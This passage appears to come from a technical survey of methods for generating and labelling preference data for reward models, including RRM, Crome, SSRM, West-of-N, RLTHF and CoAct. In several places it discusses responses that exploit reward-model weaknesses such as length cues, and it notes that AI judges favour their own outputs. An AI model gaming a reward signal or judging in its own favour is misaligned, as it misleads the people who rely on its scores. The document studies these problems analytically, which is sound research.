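| Gemini Nano 1, answering questions | 63.7% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini Nano 1, general requests | 79.7% | 74.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemini Nano 1, summaries | 74.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2B, answering questions | 60.1% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2B, general requests | 86.3% | 68.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 2B, summaries | 70.7% | 65.7% | 71.5% |

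For all four models and all three tasks, the new pairs were worse than existing comparisons when used alone but helped when added to them. Most gains were much smaller than the 10.5 points in the second row. By contrast, accuracy fell in all 12 cases when a language model had labelled the added pairs after both responses were written.

When the researchers replaced the list of qualities with a general request for a good or bad response, accuracy on the question task fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as without any new pairs. Skipping the final check lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Starting from an answer in the language model's training data and writing only a worse version made the first step unnecessary and improved results on two of the three tasks.

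The method does not specifically prevent a reward model from learning false cues. For example, its chosen responses tended to be longer than its rejected ones, so a reward model could still learn to score longer responses higher. Developers also have to know in advance which qualities matter for the task.

### Borrowed responses against false cues

A false cue is a feature such as length or bold type that often accompanies the chosen response but isn't what makes it better.

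*RRM*, short for robust reward model, describes the problem with a causal diagram. An arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second:

- The prompt and the two responses determine how well each response meets the request.
- The responses alone determine the cues, such as the difference in length, because these stay the same whatever the prompt.
- How well the responses meet the request influences the label.
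- The cues may or may not influence the label too.

The aim is a reward model whose scores don't depend on irrelevant features such as length. Ordinary preference data can't always show whether they do. If the more helpful response is always longer, a preference for helpfulness and a preference for length produce the same labels.

The remedy is to combine a prompt with responses to other prompts. The researchers shuffle the dataset twice, so that each comparison is matched with two random others. This gives six responses for each prompt, two of its own and four borrowed ones, which can form 15 pairs. One of them is the original comparison. Three of the earlier examples illustrate the rules for the 14 new pairs:

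| Prompt | First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg to get a hard yolk? | "About ten minutes in boiling water." | "Fresh bread, baked every morning." | First is better |
| Same prompt | "About three minutes in boiling water." | "Fresh bread, baked every morning." | First is better |
| Same prompt | "Paris." | "Fresh bread, baked every morning." | Tie |

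Eight of the 14 pairs combine one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response is always labeled as better. The other six combine two borrowed responses and are labeled as ties.

Borrowing weakens the link between length and winning. A prompt's own response is longer than a borrowed one about half the time. If the longer response wins 80% of the original comparisons, its share among the nine pairs with a winner is

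(0.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 9 = 53%

The same happens with any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including ones nobody has noticed.

The labels are correct only if even a rejected response is better than a response about something else. That is a reasonable assumption for the three-minute egg, but less so for a prompt that asks for help with a crime, where a rejected response that gives the help would be labeled better than a harmless slogan.

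The method also leaves room for a length bias. A reward model could give a large bonus to responses that answer the prompt, and a small bonus for length to those responses only. That rule fits all 15 pairs, because the length bonus matters only in the original comparison. The researchers offer a proof that their data removes the causal arrow from cues to labels, but it doesn't address this rule, so evidence that models don't learn it has to come from experiments.

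### What borrowing achieved

The researchers started with 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. Many of the new pairs were too easy, since an ordinary reward model can already distinguish an egg recipe from a slogan. The researchers therefore ran such a model on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those whose predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labeled 0.5. The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs, so only about 35% of the tested pairs passed.

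Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gains came from harder chat, which rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, and safety, which rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. Ordinary chat fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.5%, and reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that mathematics and code depend less on such cues, but this better explains why reasoning didn't improve than why it got worse.

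Despite the loophole, RRM evidently relied less on length than the ordinary reward model did. When each model chose the best of 64 responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the ordinary model's choices averaged 2,992 characters and RRM's averaged 1,770. After an adjustment for length, RRM's choices won 62.8% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, compared with 40.5% for the ordinary model's.

In another test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training, then to some of the candidate responses for best-of-N sampling. RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, although its training did not specify which phrase to ignore.

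The ties contributed little. Without them, a language model trained with RRM's preferences won 51.7% of the length-adjusted comparisons instead of 52.5%, and did slightly better on a second test. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that borrowed responses are effective. It adds adversarial examples, found by searching for a reward model's mistakes, and these also made reward models harder to exploit.

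### Editing one quality at a time

Borrowed responses teach a reward model to check whether an answer fits the prompt, but not what separates two answers that do. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced a method called Crome that adds this finer distinction:

1. A language model reads a comparison and names five qualities that matter for the prompt.
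2. For each quality, it lists specific features that raise or lower it.
3. It writes a worse version of the chosen response for each quality, changing nothing else if possible.
4. It writes a better version of the rejected response in the same way.
5. A language model checks each edit and rejects those that change too little or affect other qualities.
6. The developer adds neutral pairs, which combine two existing responses with an unrelated prompt and count as ties.

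The researchers work through a request for a table with two causes of global warming. The chosen response explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. The rejected one omits this and ends by referring the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. The model names accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the relevant qualities. Format matters here because the user asked for a table. For accuracy, the three kinds of new pair look like this (the egg prompt in the last row is borrowed from the earlier examples):

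| Kind of pair | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Global warming table | The chosen table, and a copy in which the gases "make the sky brighter" | The chosen table is better |
| Upgraded | Global warming table | The rejected table, and a copy that explains how the gases trap heat | The copy is better |
| Neutral | How long should I boil an egg? | The chosen table and its degraded copy | Tie |

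Neither table helps with boiling an egg, so the reward model should score them equally. Training it to do so discourages it from rewarding features that changed along with the accuracy, such as length. Srivastava and colleagues don't have to list these features, which is an advantage over methods that correct only for length.

Neutral pairs have the same loophole as RRM's ties. The researchers say these pairs should teach the reward model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A model that follows this rule exactly could still prefer a relevant answer with bullet points to an equally good one without them.

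The loss for a tie is the same as in the earlier example of lists and prose, and it is smallest when both responses have the same score. The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, so minimizing it as written would push the two scores apart.

Srivastava and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 comparisons, and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. Five qualities with two versions each give ten edited pairs per comparison, and the neutral pairs add about one more. They then applied the same filter as RRM, keeping a pair only if an ordinary reward model's prediction was at least 0.2 away from the label. For an edited pair, this means the model gave the better response at most an 80% chance of being preferred. The final dataset was about 3.5 times the size of the original, so fewer than a quarter of the new pairs survived the check and the filter.

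### Crome's results

The next table compares three reward models built on Gemma 2 9B, each of which reads both responses together. The first four rows are parts of RewardBench:

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Harder chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
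| Held-out UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

These are averages over three training runs, and Crome's overall score varied by about 0.1 points between them. The researchers also tested two other language models, and reward models that score each response separately. Crome had the highest RewardBench average in all six combinations, though RRM did better on harder chat in three of them.

RRM's lower safety score in this table fits the concern about borrowed responses to harmful prompts, but the effect isn't consistent, since its safety score rose in the original experiment and in some of the other combinations.

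The last row is harder to interpret. Crome predicted the labels in its own dataset, UltraFeedback, slightly worse than the ordinary model did. Perhaps some of those labels reward false cues, so ignoring the cues lowers accuracy. Or perhaps Crome learned Gemini's standards from the edits, and these are closer to the benchmarks' standards than to the dataset's. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so new human judgements would be a better test of both explanations.

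For best-of-N sampling, each reward model picked a response to 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the picks:

| Responses to choose from | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

The results against RRM were almost the same. Crome won 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties, whether there were 4 or 32 responses. This suggests that its advantage holds up under stronger selection, but not that it increases. Its lead appears to grow with the number of responses mainly because there are fewer ties.

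On a safety test, the researchers measured how often the selected response complied with a harmful request. With 32 responses to choose from, the rate was 39.4% for Crome, 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary model. Crome refused harmless requests about as often as the others. Choosing from more responses raised the rate of harmful answers for all three models. Crome's rate was 32.2% when there were only two responses.

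### How much depends on the editor?

The global warming example shows how hard it is to change only one quality. The upgrade for accuracy also removed the reference to the missing table, which falls under clarity and format in the model's own list. The version meant to be less concise added a new claim about sunlight that contradicts the sentence before it. Both edits passed the check, and the only edit in the example that failed was a shortened version of the rejected response.

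The labels are still correct despite these mistakes, since the upgraded response is still better and the padded one still worse. But the mistakes change what a reward model learns from the pair. For example, it could learn to penalize the contradiction in the padded response rather than the padding.

The checker can also miss errors in the original. The chosen response states that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest. Cleared land usually reflects more, and deforestation causes warming mainly by releasing carbon dioxide. The pair is still valid if the degraded copy is worse, but it does nothing to correct the original error.

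Srivastava and colleagues tested how much the choice of editor matters by replacing Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model. Crome's RewardBench average fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, and its lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. The researchers conclude that the method's strength doesn't come only from the editor's knowledge. That is plausible, since Crome still beat RRM, but about half of its lead depended on the better editor. They didn't test whether the same Gemini model would have helped as much by writing or labelling ordinary pairs.

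They also tried two other kinds of neutral pair. One paired a response with its paraphrase, and the other used a rejected response rewritten to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style. Adding any kind of neutral pair worked better than using edited pairs alone. Pairs with an unrelated prompt gave the best RewardBench average, while matching the content worked best on tests with reworded inputs. Using an unrelated prompt also requires no rewriting, which avoids editing errors.

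A theorem in the paper offers some support for editing one quality at a time. For k relevant qualities, l irrelevant features and m edited examples, it bounds the error in the estimated reward weights by a multiple of

4/k + √(8 log(k + l) / m)

The number of irrelevant features, l, appears only inside a logarithm. With five qualities (k = 5), raising l from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of examples needed to keep the second term the same. The multiplier depends on the weights that remain after setting aside the largest ones, but the proof sets aside fewer than k/80 of them, which is none when k = 5. The bound then exceeds the error from setting every weight to zero, so it guarantees nothing for the number of qualities in the experiments. The proof also assumes that edits leave irrelevant features unchanged, which the researchers acknowledge is often untrue. The support for Crome therefore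 comes from its experimental results.

### Testing with reworded inputs

*reWordBench* checks robustness more directly. It applies 28 changes to RewardBench's pairs that should not affect which response is better. One puts ten quotation marks on either side of the text, while others imitate typing errors or shorten the variable names in a program. The paper tests seven leading reward models that give scores. The model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs loses first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

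They also compared two ways to use paraphrases in training. The first adds each paraphrase as a new example with the original's score. The second is the penalty described earlier, which pulls the scores of a response and its paraphrase together. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes:

| Training | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% → 78.3% | 70.6% → 54.1% | 84.6% → 75.3% | 86.6% → 65.9% |
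| Paraphrases as examples | 93.0% → 80.8% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 85.2% → 67.0% |
| Penalty for different scores | 90.5% → 82.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty led to the smallest drops in accuracy, partly because accuracy started lower. After the changes, it was still ahead by 3 to 4 points in three of the four categories, but ordinary training remained best in safety. Explicitly training a model to score two responses equally worked better than giving it both as separate examples, which supports the use of neutral pairs.

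Srivastava and colleagues had to rebuild the test because its data wasn't public, so their figures aren't directly comparable with results on the original. On their version, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B model scored 60.0%, RRM 64.7% and Crome 72.7%. Crome did best on 21 of 23 changes, although its training didn't deliberately include any of them. It scored 67.9% with the weaker editor.

*HARVE* (2026) uses pairs with a known answer both to test reward models and to repair them. Its test contains 1,203 matched pairs of a good response and one that exploits a weakness in reward models, covering 13 kinds of exploit. Eight reward models failed badly on some kinds. The researchers used a small number of such pairs to find the directions in a model's internal state that correspond to the exploits, then removed those directions from the layer that calculates the score. This made the reward models more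 robust than further training did, and preserved their general ability. When a weakness is known, using a few carefully matched pairs to locate it may therefore work better than training on many.

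## Can a model supply the missing labels?

A language model can write thousands of response pairs in a day, but most of them contain no planted mistake or checkable answer that identifies the better response. A developer can fill in the missing labels with a reward model trained on the human comparisons already collected, or ask a general-purpose language model, called an AI judge, which response is better. The reward model can only extend what it learned from those comparisons. The judge uses knowledge and standards from its own training, and those standards may differ from people's.

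### Self-training

In self-training, a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, apply the idea to reward models for text. Their method, SSRM, is close to the way SURF uses pseudo-labels for robot clips:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled comparisons.
2. Use it to predict the better response in every unlabelled pair.
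3. Keep the predictions with a probability of at least 80%, and treat them as certain.
4. Train the reward model again on the labelled comparisons and the kept predictions.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

Any benefit from training a reward model on its own prediction for a pair has to show up on other pairs, because rounding an 80% prediction up to 100% makes the model more confident about that pair but doesn't change which response it ranks first. Suppose the human comparisons taught the model to prefer code that works. In the unlabelled pairs, working programs may also tend to handle bad input gracefully. Training on the confident predictions teaches the model to associate graceful handling of bad input with quality, so it can use that feature when it can't tell which program works. He and colleagues warn that training on all the predictions, without step 3, leaves the model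 no better than it was.

They took about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Reward model | Labels kept | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

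Self-training closed 76% of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. Gemma's predictions became more confident, so the number kept rose from about 135,000 in the first round to 231,000 in the second.

The size of the benefit depends on how many labels the researchers hid. They gave Llama only a sixteenth of the labels because, with a quarter, it had little left to gain from unlabelled data. Even a sixteenth would cost about $1 million at the earlier estimate of $24 per comparison. Some of the hidden labels, those in UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4. The experiment therefore measures how well self-training recovers a mix of human and AI labels, which isn't quite the same as recovering human preferences.

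### Self-training with 100 labels

In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) train simulated robots from recorded behaviour, starting with 100 labelled comparisons instead of the 2,000 in an earlier benchmark. The robot can't practise during training, so they first train a model to predict how the robot will move, then use that model to simulate new clips.

Three reward models then predict which clip in each pair is preferred. The pair is used only if the models' average confidence is above a threshold (85% or 95%, depending on the task) and the standard deviation of their predictions is below 0.05 or 0.08. For example, predictions of 99%, 97% and 77% average 91%, but their standard deviation is about 0.10, so the pair fails the second test.

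The next table gives average scores, where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is an expert. CQL and IQL are two algorithms for learning from recorded behaviour:

| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Walking, hopping and running, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
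| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

The apparent twentyfold saving in labels in the first row depends heavily on one of six datasets, which accounts for about 70% of LEASE's gain. LEASE's score of 98.6 on that dataset had a standard deviation of 18.1 between runs. In the second row, LEASE recovers only about a tenth of the score lost to the missing labels. The tasks also need few labels. With just 20, LEASE averaged 63.6 on the tasks in the first row, which the researchers attribute to the tasks' simple rewards.

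### Pairing the best response with the worst

A developer can look for pairs that are easy to label instead of discarding uncertain ones. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) samples N responses to a prompt, ranks them with a model trained on human comparisons, and pairs the best with the worst.

If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of 64 differ by 4.7. A wider gap makes the label more likely to be right. If a model ranks 72.5% of random pairs correctly and its errors are random and normally distributed, it would label the best and worst of 64 correctly more than 99% of the time. But real errors are less random. A model that overrates long answers, for example, will tend to pick one of the longest of the 64 as the best.

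Pace and colleagues trained a first model on half of the human labels in each dataset. They then generated 64 responses to each of the remaining prompts and trained a new reward model on human and West-of-N pairs in equal parts. For summaries of Reddit posts, they also tried simpler ways to form the new pairs. The last column shows how often the best of 64 responses, as chosen by the reward model, beat an ordinary response from the same language model. A separate model trained on held-out human choices was the judge:

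| Training data | Accuracy on human choices | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Also random pairs, labelled by the first model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Also the best response with a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Also the best response with the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs without a filter slightly lowered accuracy, which fits the warning by He and colleagues. West-of-N raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points across the datasets, while doubling the human labels typically adds about one point. Pace and colleagues think this is because its pairs are on-policy, whereas the human comparisons contain responses from other models. The gains were smaller where the first model was less accurate.

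The human budget was still large. Half of the labels means about 32,000 comparisons for the summaries and 85,000 for HH-RLHF.

The paper also shows that if the first model's predicted probability is never off by more than ε for any pair, then for very large N the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This lower bound is 90% when ε is 0.05, but only 50% when ε is 0.25. The first models ranked only 67% to 73% of held-out pairs correctly, so their worst errors were probably large. West-of-N also searches for extreme scores, where large errors are likely. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none up to N = 64.

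*Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) uses the language model being trained, rather than a separate reward model, to label new comparisons. It first trains the model with DPO on a small set of labelled comparisons, then has it write pairs of responses to new prompts. The response with the higher DPO score is labelled as better, and the model trains on these new pairs. The method gives less weight to labels that look unreliable and repeats the cycle several times. With 3.3% of the labels in UltraFeedback, or about 2,000, it did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training on the whole dataset. Some of the improvement may come from the new responses rather than their labels, because the full dataset contains only responses from other models.

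### How many candidates?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that the labeller always picks the best of the N candidates correctly. In their simplest case, the rejected response is a separate random draw. If F(y) is the share of the language model's responses that are no better than y, the learned score is approximately

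r(y) = (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

The ranking is correct for any N, but the size of the margins depends on N. For a response better than 90% of the others and one better than 50%, the formula gives:

| N | Margin | Predicted preference for the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 16 | 8.82 | over 99.9% |

People's opinion of the two responses is the same in every row, so the margins no longer estimate how many people would prefer the better response, as they would with ordinary preference data. A developer who uses these scores in reinforcement learning may have to adjust the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, because larger scores outweigh that penalty more easily.

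Large margins are easier to learn from a small sample. But as N grows, nearly every comparison involves one of the very best responses, and middling ones are rarely compared with each other. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With responses from Llama 3.1 8B and a strong reward model as the labeller, larger N helped when comparisons were few and made little difference when they were plentiful. For example, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2.

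Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce. However, they count choosing the best of 16 as one label. They write that a knockout tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, or four for 16 candidates, but four is the number of rounds, and finding the winner takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 labels would then require 30,720 human judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 labels with N = 2. A large N may still save work for images that people can take in at a glance, but probably not for long answers.

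When a reward model does the labelling, each comparison takes almost no effort to label, so under this theory a small N is best. But Pace and colleagues found that N = 2 was harmful and that the benefit grew with N. The theory doesn't account for wrong labels, which become rarer as N grows because the gap between the best and worst response widens.

### A model's mistakes come back as labels

The main danger of self-training is that the model's errors become training data. Suppose a reward model trained on 1,000 human comparisons has learned to favor longer answers. It then labels unjudged pairs by length, and the new reward model is trained on thousands more examples in which the longer answer wins. Nothing in this process corrects the bias, because the biased model produces every new label.

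A confidence filter removes the pairs that the model labels with low confidence, where random mistakes are most common, but it keeps the mistakes made with high confidence. In the example, the model's confidence is highest when one answer is far longer than the other, so the filter keeps the pairs in which length had the most influence. Using a group of reward models doesn't solve the problem if they all learned the bias from the same 1,000 comparisons.

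LEASE's filter shows how modest the effect can be. On three robot-hand datasets, the pseudo-labels were right 85.4% of the time without a filter and 87.4% with both thresholds, so the filter removed about one error in seven. Confidence alone gave 86.0%. Even so, leaving out the filter made the trained robots worse on all the locomotion datasets. The paper's bound on the reward model's expected loss includes the term

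η × Ω

where η is the share of wrong pseudo-labels and Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair. Adding more simulated clips shrinks other parts of the bound but not this one.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines labels from a language model with a small number of human ones. In one experiment, the researchers removed the human labels and let the reward model refine the language model's labels by itself. After five rounds, its accuracy on HH-RLHF had risen from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, it reached 87.7%.

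SSRM improved far more without new human labels, but it started with many correct labels and added pairs the model hadn't trained on. In the RLTHF experiment, the language model had already labelled every pair, so the loop could only choose among existing labels. Self-training seems to work when a model hasn't yet applied what it has learned to new examples, but it can't supply a standard missing from the original labels.

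### What an AI judge adds

An AI judge can break this loop, since its knowledge doesn't come from the same comparisons. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of AI labels against human ones. They had a language model label pairs of responses, trained a reward model on its choices, and used the reward model to train a policy. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. On a test of harmlessness, the policy trained on AI labels did better than the one trained on human labels.

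The same study estimated that a label cost about $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person. The human figure is for a quick judgement paid at a flat rate per word, so it is far below the $24 estimated earlier for three careful annotators. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the cost of an AI label still depends on how much text the judge reads and writes. An average record in HelpSteer3-Preference has about 1,500 tokens. Reading it in both orders would cost 1.5 cents at an assumed $5 per million tokens, plus the cost of the judge's written reasoning.

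Later results suggest that label quality depends on the task. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used DPO to train small language models on either GPT-4o's labels or the original human ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the starting model. On TL;DR, the win rates were almost equal, at 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 59.4% with human ones. They were also close on HH-RLHF, at 49.2% and 51.0%, but there neither set of labels clearly improved the model.

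In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to judge solutions to mathematics and physics problems. The models they trained did about equally well whether or not GPT-5 could see the correct answers. This is good evidence that a strong judge can replace an answer key for such problems. We can infer little from it about poems or tone of voice, where there is no correct answer to recognize.

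Agreement with people can also hide biases that judges share, such as the position bias described earlier. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that LLM judges can also favor their own outputs. For this reason, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues chose a judge from a different company to evaluate models trained on GPT-4o's labels.

As with human annotators, using several model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Evaluation by another language model may not reveal a bias in the labels, because that model can share the bias. Detecting it requires some human judgements that were not used in training.

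### Spending a small human budget where it matters

Several methods reduce the number of new human labels by having a model label most pairs and people label the rest. They differ mainly in how they choose the pairs that people label.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) decide which pairs people should label and which a language model should label. They train a model to predict how well a reward model would perform under a given split, and a routing program searches for the split with the best predicted performance. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

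The router chooses the share of human labels for each dataset. It first needs examples that have both human and model labels, and the researchers collected about 10,000 of them. Collecting that many is a substantial expense for a developer who has to build a router from scratch, but the researchers found that theirs also worked on other datasets.

RLTHF looks for labels that the language model probably got wrong:

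1. A language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and calculates the margin of each pair, which is negative if it disagrees with the label.
3. The developer keeps the labels with large positive margins and reverses those with very negative ones.
4. People label the pairs that come next, whose margins are low but not low enough for an automatic reversal.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the more reliable AI labels.
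6. The process repeats from step 2, and the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The repetition in step 5 keeps the many AI labels from outweighing the few human ones. Repeating the human labels eight times worked less well, probably because of overfitting. When the researchers dropped both the repetition and the removal of doubtful AI labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached only 75.8% after five rounds, barely more than with no human labels.

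People labelled 6% of HH-RLHF, or about 9,700 comparisons, and 7% of TL;DR, or about 6,500. Because the process ran on a random quarter of each dataset, they saw about a quarter of the pairs in that part. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. The table shows win rates against the starting model after DPO, measured as before:

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
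|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plus 6% to 7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs carefully clearly helped, but no new annotators took part. The "human" answers were labels from the existing datasets, after a reward model trained on all the original labels had reversed 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The test also used these corrected labels, which are probably easier for another reward model to predict than fresh human choices. A real project might therefore need people to label more than 6% or 7% of the pairs.

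CoAct is designed for problems with a definite answer. The language model solves each problem eight times. A solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen response, and one with the rarest answer becomes the rejected response. The label counts as reliable if at least four of the eight attempts agree (five for physics).

In each round, CoAct sends 300 pairs for checking. Half are the pairs with the least agreement. The other half are the supposedly reliable pairs whose problems differ most, in the model's internal representation, from problems with verified labels. Checking this second half matters because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. In the fourth round with Llama 3 8B, between 83% and 87% of the pairs selected by difference had wrong labels, and a filter based on agreement alone would have accepted them all.

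Verified labels made up between 17% and 35% of the training pairs in each round, or 1,200 labels over four rounds. CoAct also has the model write new problems similar to those it solved correctly. The next table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after the fourth round:

| Training data | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified pairs only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
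| Also the model's own labels | 41.2% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| Also new problems | 39.9% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Both additions | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The model's own labels helped most on school mathematics and hardly at all on competition problems, where the model started at 4.6% accuracy. In the first round on those problems, CoAct did worse than checking random pairs, probably because most of the model's answers were wrong. The physics results are uncertain because the test has only 156 questions, so the difference between 13.5% and 16.0% is about four answers.

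As with RLTHF, the human experts were simulated, in this case by GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. GPT-5's 300 labels per round show how many reliable judgements the method needs, but people working through competition problems without an answer key would take much longer and make more mistakes.
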